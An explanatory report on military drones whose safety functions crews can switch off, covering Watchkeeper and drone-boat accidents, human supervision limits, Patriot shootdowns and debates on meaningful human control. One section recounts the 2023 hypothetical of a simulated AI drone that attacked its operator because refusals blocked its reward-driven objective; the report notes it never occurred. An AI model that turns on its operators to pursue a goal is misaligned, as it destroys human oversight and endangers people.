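The people who should have questioned the decision lacked the training and information to do so. The officer who authorised the flight came to the control station but did not put on a headset, so he could not discuss the problem fully with the crew. He had taken a general course in authorising flights but had no training specific to Watchkeeper. The flying supervisor had no Watchkeeper qualification and did not know the drone was having trouble landing until it crashed. The panel recommended Watchkeeper training for authorising officers and a Watchkeeper qualification for supervisors. It also found that landing with cloud in the way had become normal practice, which it counted as a contributory factor.

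Those recommendations would make a hasty override less likely but no less dangerous. The 2016 report on the second crash still describes the 20 m setting as part of the system. Engineers had written technical notes on the first crash almost a year before the second. In the meantime, the main protection was the judgement of crews and supervisors.

### Accidents with nothing reported off

In July 2025, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat built by Saronic stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix its software, a drone boat built by BlackSea hit its starboard side, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the boats from the video as a Saronic Corsair and a BlackSea GARC, and said the GARC seemed to continue on its course afterwards.

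Nobody has reported that a safety function was off on either boat. A stationary boat in open water is a fairly easy obstacle, so the GARC should have avoided it. Its sensors may have missed the low grey hull, its software may have detected the hull but lost the warning on the way to the controls, or the crew may have disabled collision avoidance. The anonymous source in the Reuters story blamed both this accident and the capsizing in June on a combination of software failures and human error. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. Its Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, but neither side has said publicly what, if anything, L3Harris's software did wrong.

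Watchkeeper drones also crashed without any reported override, so a review that looked only at overrides would miss some causes. Two more crashed in early 2017, and Janes reported that the inquiries had revealed shortfalls in the type's flight-control system and its ability to operate in the cold. In the first crash, according to Cambrian News, moisture built up in a sensor that measures airspeed, the automated flight systems malfunctioned, and the drone stalled and fell into the sea.

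### The thought experiment of 2023

Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described the best-known drone accident of this kind at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in spring 2023, but it never took place. According to the society's report, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2023), a drone in a simulated test had to find and destroy air-defence missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. The drone had been trained to treat destroying the sites as the preferred outcome, and it attacked the operator because the operator's refusals interfered with that goal.

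The story spread widely at the start of June. Losey and Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* that on 2 June an Air Force spokesperson said the service had never run such a simulation and called it "a hypothetical thought experiment". The society added a correction to its own report, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduced. In it, Hamilton said "We've never run that experiment" and explained that the idea had come from outside the military. He still thought the outcome plausible.

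If the story had been true, it would have been the only case here in which software removed a safety function to pursue its objective. In the Baltimore, Channel Islands and Watchkeeper accidents, people changed the settings, by choice or by mistake. The scenario does describe a possible design error, in which a system is rewarded for destroying targets and an operator's refusal carries no weight. Someone reviewing an armed drone could reasonably ask how its developers trained it. But the story is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, and it should not be listed as an incident.

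### What so few cases can show

All four accidents with a safety function off or overridden happened in tests or training, and none seems to have killed anyone. The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 killed people in a war, but they involved ground-based air defence and belong in the discussion of human supervision. Tests could be more or less risky than combat. Test crews use immature software and change its settings often, so they may make more mistakes like the one in the Channel Islands accident. But they also have rescue boats and engineers close by, and no enemy is jamming their radios. Nobody has published a comparable account from Ukraine, where armed forces use far more drones and one-way drones destroy most of the evidence.

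Whether an accident becomes public depends on who was nearby. The Baltimore boat hit a civilian's boat. In the Channel Islands case, the Navy had to ask the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol for help, and sources then talked to a reporter. Reuters obtained a video of the July collision. A similar accident on a closed range, with no one in the water and no camera, might never become public.

Britain publishes much more, but slowly. The Ministry of Defence released its *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) on 12 August 2016, 22 months after the crash and nine months after the second crash. American records, where they exist, can lack detail. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, covers the Channel Islands accident in *Incident 1561* (2026). Its editors created the entry a year after the accident, list a single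 news report and don't mention the interlock. According to the public entry on the Lake Erie collision by NOAA (2024), the US ocean and weather agency, the Coast Guard was asking for details of the drone boat's collision-avoidance system. The entry doesn't state whether the system was on.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how often crews switch functions off without an accident. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips and has four accidents, three of them with collision avoidance off. If the function was off on 9,000 trips, the accident rate was one in 3,000 with it off and one in 1,000 with it on, so the trips with it off were safer. If it was off on only 100 trips, the rate with it off was three in 100, about 300 times the rate with it on. Even the true rates would need careful interpretation, because crews may switch the function off mainly in empty water or mainly in difficult conditions.

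The same problem affects comparisons between makers. BlackSea and its predecessor appear in all three American boat accidents described here, but a company whose boats do much of the Navy's testing will probably be involved in many of the accidents, even if its boats are as safe as anyone else's. BlackSea was making about 32 boats a month when The Baltimore Banner visited, and The Maritime Executive put deliveries at more than 100 by August 2025.

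A single well-investigated case can show how an accident happens, even if nobody knows how common the problem is. The Watchkeeper inquiries established that an override intended to stop aborts could also loosen the test for a landing, and one crash would have been enough to justify changing that. If Manson's account is right, the Channel Islands case showed that one mistaken message could start a drone under tow. The figures needed to calculate accident rates are missing, but armed forces could supply them fairly easily if their drones log each change of setting. They would need to count how many trips began with a given function off and how many of those ended in an accident, and could publish these counts without revealing where any drone had been.

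## Whether a supervisor can stand in for a function that is off

When a crew switches off collision avoidance, the usual replacement is a person who watches a screen and can stop the drone. That person has to do everything the function did, from spotting the obstacle to braking, and will usually be slower. Often there is too little time for a person to do this. Even when there is enough time, the supervisor will fail if they have stopped paying attention or if the screen repeats an error the software has already made.

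### The time budget

The supervisor has to notice the obstacle, understand that the boat is heading for it, decide what to do and give the command. The video also takes time to arrive over the radio link, and the command takes time to go back. In an invented example, an alert supervisor with a good connection takes 2 s to notice, 1.5 s to understand, 1 s to decide and 0.5 s to press the button. The link adds 1 s, so the total is 6 s.

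The boat in the earlier stopping-distance example travels at 15 m/s and needs 75 m to brake. If a supervisor's command takes 6 s to reach the brakes, the boat covers another 90 m first and needs 165 m to stop, compared with 90 m when its own software reacts within a second. If the obstacle appears on the screen at 100 m, the boat has 10 m left when it starts to slow down, and it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The supervisor has made no mistake but has reduced the collision speed by only 1 m/s. For the boat to stop in time, every step, including the link delay, would have had to be finished within about 1.7 s.

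A supervisor who checks five boats in turn, for 2 s each, leaves each boat unwatched for 8 s at a time. If an obstacle appears just after the supervisor has looked away, the delay grows to 14 s and the boat needs 285 m. If the cameras can show an obstacle at 225 m, the supervisor must look within 4 s of its appearing, and will look too late for 40 percent of obstacles that appear at random moments.

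Researchers estimate how many drones one person can control with a measure called fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for drone fleets, describes it as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a vehicle can run before it needs attention again, divided by the time each spell of attention takes. If a boat needs a 2 s look every 10 s, the fan-out is five. But looking every 10 s is safe only if the cameras show obstacles 285 m away. At 225 m the boat needs a look every 6 s, so one person can watch three boats, and at 165 m a single boat takes all of the supervisor's attention. A crew that switches off collision avoidance therefore has to cut the number of boats per supervisor. *GURU* notes that US civil rules bar anyone from flying more than one small drone at a time, or acting as visual observer for more than one, without a waiver.

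### How long people take

Experiments suggest that 6 s is optimistic. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on AI hazard detection for ships, cites early results on highly automated inland vessels in which people could be expected to need more than 20 s to take over, even in simplified scenarios. At 15 m/s with a 20 s delay, the boat needs 375 m. Someone who only has to press "stop" should be quicker, because taking over requires understanding the situation well enough to steer.

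Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, tested takeovers with 32 people, half of them licensed navigators and half regular gamers. Each supervised a simulated passenger ferry that crossed a canal by itself at 3 knots. The ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second boat, and the supervisor had to avoid both. Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds to act before a collision. They supervised one ferry in light traffic or three in heavier traffic, and the software either asked them to take over or gave no warning.

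| Time available | Ferries | Warning | Took over in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | One or three | With or without | 100% |
| 20 s | One | Yes | 100% |
| 20 s | One | No | 75% |
| 20 s | Three | Yes | 75% |
| 20 s | Three | No | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only a handful of sessions, so a larger trial could easily change the figures. The pattern is plausible, though, and the last row matters most because on some drones the switch that turns off collision avoidance also turns off the warnings.

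Three sessions ended in a collision even though the participant had taken control in time. In the model that Cheng and colleagues built from their data, the chance of taking over while both boats were still at a safe distance was 69 percent with 60 s available and 20 percent with 20 s. Navigators did no better than gamers.

The same experiment tested vigilance by having some participants watch for 5 minutes before the emergency and others for 30. The longer wait bored people but had only minor effects on their performance, according to *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024). That is mildly reassuring for short missions, but the participants knew they were in an experiment and on camera, and half an hour is much shorter than a night watch.

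### Watching several vehicles

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy barely changed when the next clip had two or four more drones, but it fell when the number jumped by eight or more. After a small reduction, people reported the same or a higher workload. The participants were online volunteers who never had to control anything. Still, the result is a reason for caution when transferring one supervisor's drones to a colleague mid-mission, since the colleague's total may suddenly double.

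Drones may also be harder to watch than ground vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched for vehicles converging on a simulated car or drone at 15 m/s. Hazards could come from eight positions on one level around the car, and from 14 positions on three levels around the drone. Participants reported less awareness and a higher workload when watching the drone. A vest that vibrated to indicate a hazard's position raised their awareness ratings without adding to the workload, so a better interface can offset some of the loss. These are participants' own ratings, which may reflect confidence more than knowledge. The hazards started only about 50 m away and reached the hovering drone in little over 3 s, so a supervisor working to a 6 s budget would have had no time to move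 it.

The most encouraging result comes from a field exercise that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In the exercise, one commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones through missions in a mock town. Software estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as speech and physical effort, and classed it as overload in 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates. Only two trained commanders took part, so the study shows that this is possible but not how many soldiers could do it.

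The robots in that exercise planned their own routes and avoided obstacles themselves. The commander gave orders such as "survey this building", and software picked which robots would go. The result therefore supports the use of large swarms with flight-safety functions on, but it is not evidence that a supervisor can replace those functions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that as robots become more autonomous, the human role moves from control to command, in which a leader sets the intent and limits and leaves the execution to others. Switching off collision avoidance reverses that move, because the supervisor has to go back to watching for buoys in each vehicle's path.

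### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known failure of human supervision over a weapon involved Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system. In its semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and busier airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, and the Army came to rely on the mode after crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

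In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

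The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the many contributing causes that the RAF inquiry found. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw less of the surrounding airspace.

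The crew had about a minute to decide, ten times as long as the boat supervisor had. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had almost no information that could have contradicted it. At least in the British account, a person made the decision to fire, but this did not prevent the shootdown. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

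Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, which SpaceNews called a close call. After the Tornado, commanders had also added what amounted to an interlock by keeping the launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". The following week, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

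Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The accident resembles the one in Channel Islands Harbor, where releasing an interlock was apparently enough to start a drone boat under tow. A human check protects people only if the person making it knows what the system will do once released. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unfair because the crews in both cases had done what their training and their commanders encouraged.

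### What Army research concluded

Hawley was an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, which investigated at the request of Major General Michael Vane. Vane had asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor an automated system to stay vigilant. Long periods without errors make them complacent, and when something does go wrong they are slow to work out what is happening.

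He believes the Army had trusted the system naively and treated supervising it as a lighter version of operating it. He argues that supervision needs more expertise, because the operator has to know how the software reaches its conclusions to spot a wrong one. Patriot training had concentrated on rote drills. He concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode.

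Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his account partly vindicates him. But the RAF inquiry criticised the same training, for teaching crews to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. The Army later added checks before launch and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it didn't lengthen training much, and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. When Hawley wrote, similar errors were still turning up in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

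A supervisor's name on a drone crew's duty roster is therefore weak evidence of a safeguard. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. That applies fairly well to what the crew's screen shows, but it is too pessimistic for flight safety, because the crew can still change the drones' speed, their operating area and how many are flying.

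### What makes the substitution workable

Slowing down helps most, and any crew can do it. The table uses the same boat, which brakes at 1.5 m/s².

| Who reacts | Delay | Distance needed at 15 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 1 s | 90 m | 15.9 m/s |
| One supervisor, one boat, rehearsed stop | 4 s | 135 m | 12.3 m/s |
| One supervisor, one boat | 6 s | 165 m | 10.5 m/s |
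| One supervisor, five boats, worst case | 14 s | 285 m | 6.2 m/s |
| A supervisor who needs 20 s to take over | 20 s | 375 m | 4.6 m/s |

The 4 s in the second row applies to a crew that has agreed beforehand to stop for anything unidentified, which removes most of the time needed to understand the situation and decide. It also depends on the supervisor having a single stop button that they have used before on this boat. A stop command that nobody has tried since the last software update may not work.

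The supervisor's command also needs a data link. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote control of inland ships and found that total loss of the data connection remains a critical concern. It concluded that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship can hold a safe position or course by itself. A drone boat has no wheelhouse, so a crew that relies on a supervisor should at least leave the lost-link behaviour on. To cover both a lost link and a distracted supervisor, the boat can be set to keep moving only while it receives a fresh confirmation every few seconds. If the interval is 3 s, the boat can travel up to 45 m before it registers a lapse. This doesn't help if the supervisor confirms out of habit.

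A partial safety function is often better than none. *Foundation models on the bridge* proposes that a ship's software carry out one cautious manoeuvre between the alert and a person taking over, which that person can override immediately. A crew that won't tolerate full collision avoidance might accept a boat that only slows down when it detects something.

A second observer can help if that person has a different view of the scene. Two people who each miss one hazard in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but only if their misses are unrelated. If both watch the same video and spray covers the lens, they miss the same things. An observer in a chase boat therefore helps more than a second person watching the screen. There is some evidence that people also hand over better than machines do. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed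 47 ship's captains about being called to the bridge. Of the 37 who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the handover by the officer on watch as effective, and 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective. The captains also estimated that they needed about 3 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation, so an expert who is on call but elsewhere can't stand in for a flight-safety function.

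An empty area reduces the number of hazards the supervisor has to catch. A supervisor who misses one hazard in ten will have a collision every 10 hours on average in a harbour with one hazard an hour, and every 10,000 hours on a range with one hazard every 1,000 hours. Someone has to check that the area is empty and keep it that way. Nobody managed that in Baltimore, where the rower was the one who saw the danger in time.

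### When the person does better

Some safety functions perform badly enough that an attentive person does better. In the ferry experiment, collision avoidance was on and working as designed, and it stopped the ferry in front of the second boat. Anyone looking at the whole canal could see the problem. An attentive person would also do better on a boat under tow, or in a crowded harbour where the software reacts to glare and wakes. When the supervisor has one vehicle moving at walking pace and a minute to act, switching the function off and steering by hand may well be safer.

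People also cope better than software with ambiguity if they have time and outside information. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle" because it sorts everything into fixed categories, and he regards unclear cases as the operator's job. The RAF inquiry thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had seen the wider air picture.

But people also have a poor record of identifying targets. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Friendly fire also still happens. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary military assessment reported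 in Slayton (2026), *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. The pilot survived. The investigation is still open, so it is too early to say whether software, a person or both caused the error. Anyone who proposes replacing a target limit with a supervisor should have to show that the particular supervisor, using the particular screen, makes fewer mistakes than the limit.

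Against many fast targets, a supervisor is usually a worse choice than the automated function. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against a mass ballistic-missile attack, because approving each shot would overwhelm the crew. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took them out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request authorisation. No more missiles came during the campaign, so the effect of the restriction was never tested.

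## Whether a drone with switchable safety functions is under human control

People were at the controls in both Patriot shootdowns that killed airmen in 2003, but Hawley concluded that a badly trained crew leaves such a weapon fully automated in practice. Since 2013, the usual term for what a weapon needs beyond a person at the controls has been "meaningful human control". People who use the term mostly agree that humans should keep a real say over the use of force, but they disagree about whether switching off a safety function exercises that control or gives it up.

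### Article 36 and the first conditions

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) welcomed the promise but objected that the government had not spelled out what "human control" required. The group argued that it requires more than setting some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, which someone always does.

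The group named three requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. All three requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may cover several objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment.

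To apply this to a drone, a reviewer has to find the person who started each attack and ask what they knew. An operator who doesn't know that a limit is switched off can't know what effects to expect, although Article 36 did not list the weapon's settings among the necessary information.

The phrase soon spread without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people might mean control over the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. The choice determines whether flight-safety functions count at all. For example, switching off collision avoidance on a reconnaissance boat matters a great deal if control concerns the whole system, but has no effect on control if it concerns only attacks.

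### Horowitz and Scharre's three conditions

In 2014 another campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a stricter standard, under which commanders would need full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, replied that hardly any weapon has ever met this standard, because even a stone from a sling can't be recalled and commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult.

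They looked instead at how people use weapons now, and arrived at three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

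Horowitz and Scharre's example of a failure of human control is a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on machines for information, but uses it to judge whether to fire. In their view, a trained operator who understands how a missile behaves and where it fails can control its use even without an abort command. By this standard, a drone without a receiver could be under human control if its operator knew before launch exactly what it would do.

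A weakness of the method is that it rejects any definition of human control that would exclude weapons in uncontroversial use, even though existing practice can be poor. Horowitz and Scharre count human-supervised air defences, which at least 30 countries have, as controlled. Yet they also cite the Patriot shootdowns as a real example of a weapon striking the wrong target with perhaps nobody responsible. Their training condition partly reconciles these positions, since on Hawley's evidence the Patriot crews would have failed it.

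### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) build on the moral philosophy of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

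Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The condition also covers how the system would behave if circumstances were different. If children were near the target, for example, it would have to detect them and then behave as the people behind it would want. A good record is not enough, because a system can get the right answers by relying on the wrong features. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The same test applies to a drone's settings display, which must show the geofence as off if it is off. A display that repeats the last command fails this test, even when it happens to be correct.

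The relevant people may be designers, commanders or legislators rather than operators, so a self-driving car can be under human control while following traffic rules that its passenger would rather ignore. Tracking also comes in degrees, according to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons do not always settle which choice is right. Suppose a supply boat could reach wounded soldiers sooner by cutting through a fishing fleet. The reasons on each side may favour neither setting of its collision avoidance, in which case a reviewer can't use tracking to decide which setting is right.

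The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone means well. An armed force cannot fix this by appointing someone to take the blame. Kozlovski stresses that the responsible person must have the training to act on that responsibility, and that the system must give them the technical means to do so.

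Their discussion of airliners comes close to the drone problem. Pilots normally defer to collision avoidance in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, for instance when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding theirs. A pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand whether the system will allow an override. A pilot who skips the check and then cannot override the system may be responsible for the crash. Designers have a matching duty not to make the check unduly difficult. For a drone, the crew would have to inspect the configuration before launch, and the maker would have to give them a practical way to do so.

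### Control spread over the planning process

The researcher Ekelhof doubts that the operator is the right person to examine. Her ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), which gives her own views and not the organisation's, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. Staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

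The pilot's position looks uncomfortably like that of the person with the light bulb, although the pilot has been told far more. Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to assess control by judging the pilot, because people at several stages set the objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and choose weapons, so control is distributed across the organisation. Her research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, which makes it a good guide to how air forces plan such attacks.

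Applying her view to a drone means listing the decisions that led to the flight, finding out who made each one and on what information, and checking that the information still held at the moment of attack. The bombing example suits this view because a compound doesn't move and staff had time to study it. A drone that searches an area for vehicles attacks something no planner has seen, so human control depends much more on the decisions about area, duration and target type.

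### Three views of the switch

The simplest argument for letting crews override safety functions is that operators don't control a machine that ignores their commands. Liu and Xu (2025) apply this argument to medicine in *Human-controllable AI*. A doctor who disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion must be able to change it, and a design that stops the change from taking effect undermines control. A drone crew may likewise know that an "obstacle" is only spray on the lens. If the software could overrule the crew, it would be hard to hold them responsible for what followed.

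The argument is stronger for commands to stop than for commands to go ahead. A drone that keeps attacking after an abort command is doing something its operator no longer wants. A warhead that won't arm within 100 m of its crew only takes away an option, and the crew can still call off the attack. Someone can therefore consistently want both an abort command that always works and an arming distance that nobody can shorten.

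Limits that the crew cannot lift are arguably also a form of control, because they let the person who authorises an attack know how far its effects can reach. A ten-minute limit, for example, would keep the V2U within a small part of the area it could otherwise reach. If the crew can cancel that limit in flight, a commander who approved the smaller area has in effect approved the larger one. The tracking condition supports this view, since a drone that stays inside its commander's limits against the operator's wishes may be responding to the right person's reasons.

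Human control requires more than predictability. A landmine stays where soldiers put it, but nobody decides whom it kills. A fixed limit is also based on what people knew when they set it. When a false satellite signal shifts a geofence, a crew that can see the error has more control if it can lift the fence.

Others hold that the important decisions come before launch, in design, testing, training and the choice of place and time, so one switch does little to determine whether a drone is under human control. This view fits the early history of meaningful human control. According to a post from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the earliest version of the concept did not entail physical control over the weapon, and later work included the processes and doctrines that armed forces use to manage war. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* similarly recommends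 tracing human judgment through a weapon's whole life cycle. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, observe that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, since the context and the limits on its use usually matter more. For example, an attack drone with no geofence over an empty sea may be under better control than one with every safety function on over a town.

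Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven examine the scholar Roorda's version of this view, which is that following NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough for human control. They agree that control doesn't require someone to be present at the moment of attack, but they doubt that commanders can do everything the procedures would require. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would need to consider about an autonomous drone, including whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

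Switches also create a problem because someone can change the drone's configuration after planners approve it. The planners' decisions were then about a drone configured differently from the one in use. One switch has little effect on whether the drone is under human control only if the planners considered what would happen with it in either position.

### Meaningful human command

In a 2026 paper, Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing the term "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They think the first term assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. They rely on Australian military doctrine, in which command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is narrower and means making sure subordinates carry out orders. Their model is mission command, a practice with Prussian origins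 in which leaders also say how much risk they accept.

The criticism is fair to Article 36, which wants a positive human action for every attack. It is less fair to the other accounts, since Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall, the Delft philosophers accept control at a distance, and Ekelhof argues that control lies mostly outside the cockpit.

The proposal could be applied to safety switches. Commanders state constraints along with their intent, so they could also specify which safety functions must stay on, which ones the operator may suspend and for what purpose. An operator who then lifts a geofence is using delegated authority, and one who goes beyond the order is disobeying it. The proposal works less well if the drone is the subordinate. Mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No"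 to whether machines can meet several of its principles. A drone can't explain why it exceeded an order or face the consequences, as a soldier can, so a person still has to answer for what it does.

### Three overrides compared

Suppose an attack drone searches for armoured vehicles and its operator confirms each target. A geofence keeps the drone inside an area that the commander's staff have checked for civilians. The geofence could be turned off in three ways.

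In the deliberate case, a trained operator follows a vehicle that has driven 400 m past the boundary. The operator looks at the ground there through the camera, suspends the geofence, and restores it afterwards. In the accidental case, an operator picks the wrong menu item and doesn't notice. In the unit-wide case, technicians load all 40 of the unit's drones with a mission file that turns the geofence off, because a map error had made several turn round the week before. The soldier who launches one of them believes the geofence is on.

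| How the geofence goes off | If obeying an override is control | If fixed limits are control | If earlier decisions are control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately, by a trained operator | Controlled | Not controlled, because the drone can leave the area the commander approved | Controlled if the commander allowed for such crossings |
| By accident | Not controlled, unless any command counts | Not controlled, and a locked geofence would have prevented it | Depends on what lies beyond the boundary and whether planners considered it |
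| Across the unit, without the launcher's knowledge | The technicians' choice took effect, but the launcher has lost control | Not controlled | Controlled only if the planners knew and adjusted the mission |

The clearest disagreement is over the deliberate override. It meets Horowitz and Scharre's conditions because a trained person made an informed decision. It also meets the tracing condition because the operator understands both the drone and their own responsibility. Whether it meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons the drone should follow. The operator wanted to catch the vehicle, while the commander wanted to keep the attack inside an area that staff had checked. An order specifying when operators may cross the boundary would remove most of this conflict.

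An operator can deliberately select an override without knowing all its effects. The first Watchkeeper crew meant to select Master Override, but probably didn't know that it also loosened the drone's test for whether it had landed. By Horowitz and Scharre's standard, the crew controlled the decision to continue the approach, but not that side effect.

The accidental override is a problem for the view that a drone is under human control if it obeys commands. The boat in Channel Islands Harbor seems to have responded to a message that an operator sent, but nobody would call it controlled. The view has to require that the command expresses a decision, which depends on what the operator knows. The operator also needs time to correct a mistake. At 25 m/s, a drone 2 km inside the boundary takes at least 80 s to reach it, so an operator who sees a clear warning can probably correct the mistake.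 From 500 m it may take only 20 s, which is about as long as some people need to take over a vessel.

The unit-wide setting is probably the worst of the three, though nobody made a slip or disobeyed. The operator still confirms every target, which formally meets Article 36's requirement of a positive action, but does so believing that staff have checked the surroundings, and they haven't checked beyond the boundary. Tracing fails in the way the Delft philosophers describe if the technicians know about the setting but leave its consequences to the operators, and the operators accept responsibility for a drone they misunderstand. The setting also affects more flights. If an operator makes the menu mistake once in 100 flights, 40 flights will produce 0.4 such mistakes on average, whereas the mission file removes the geofence from all 40.

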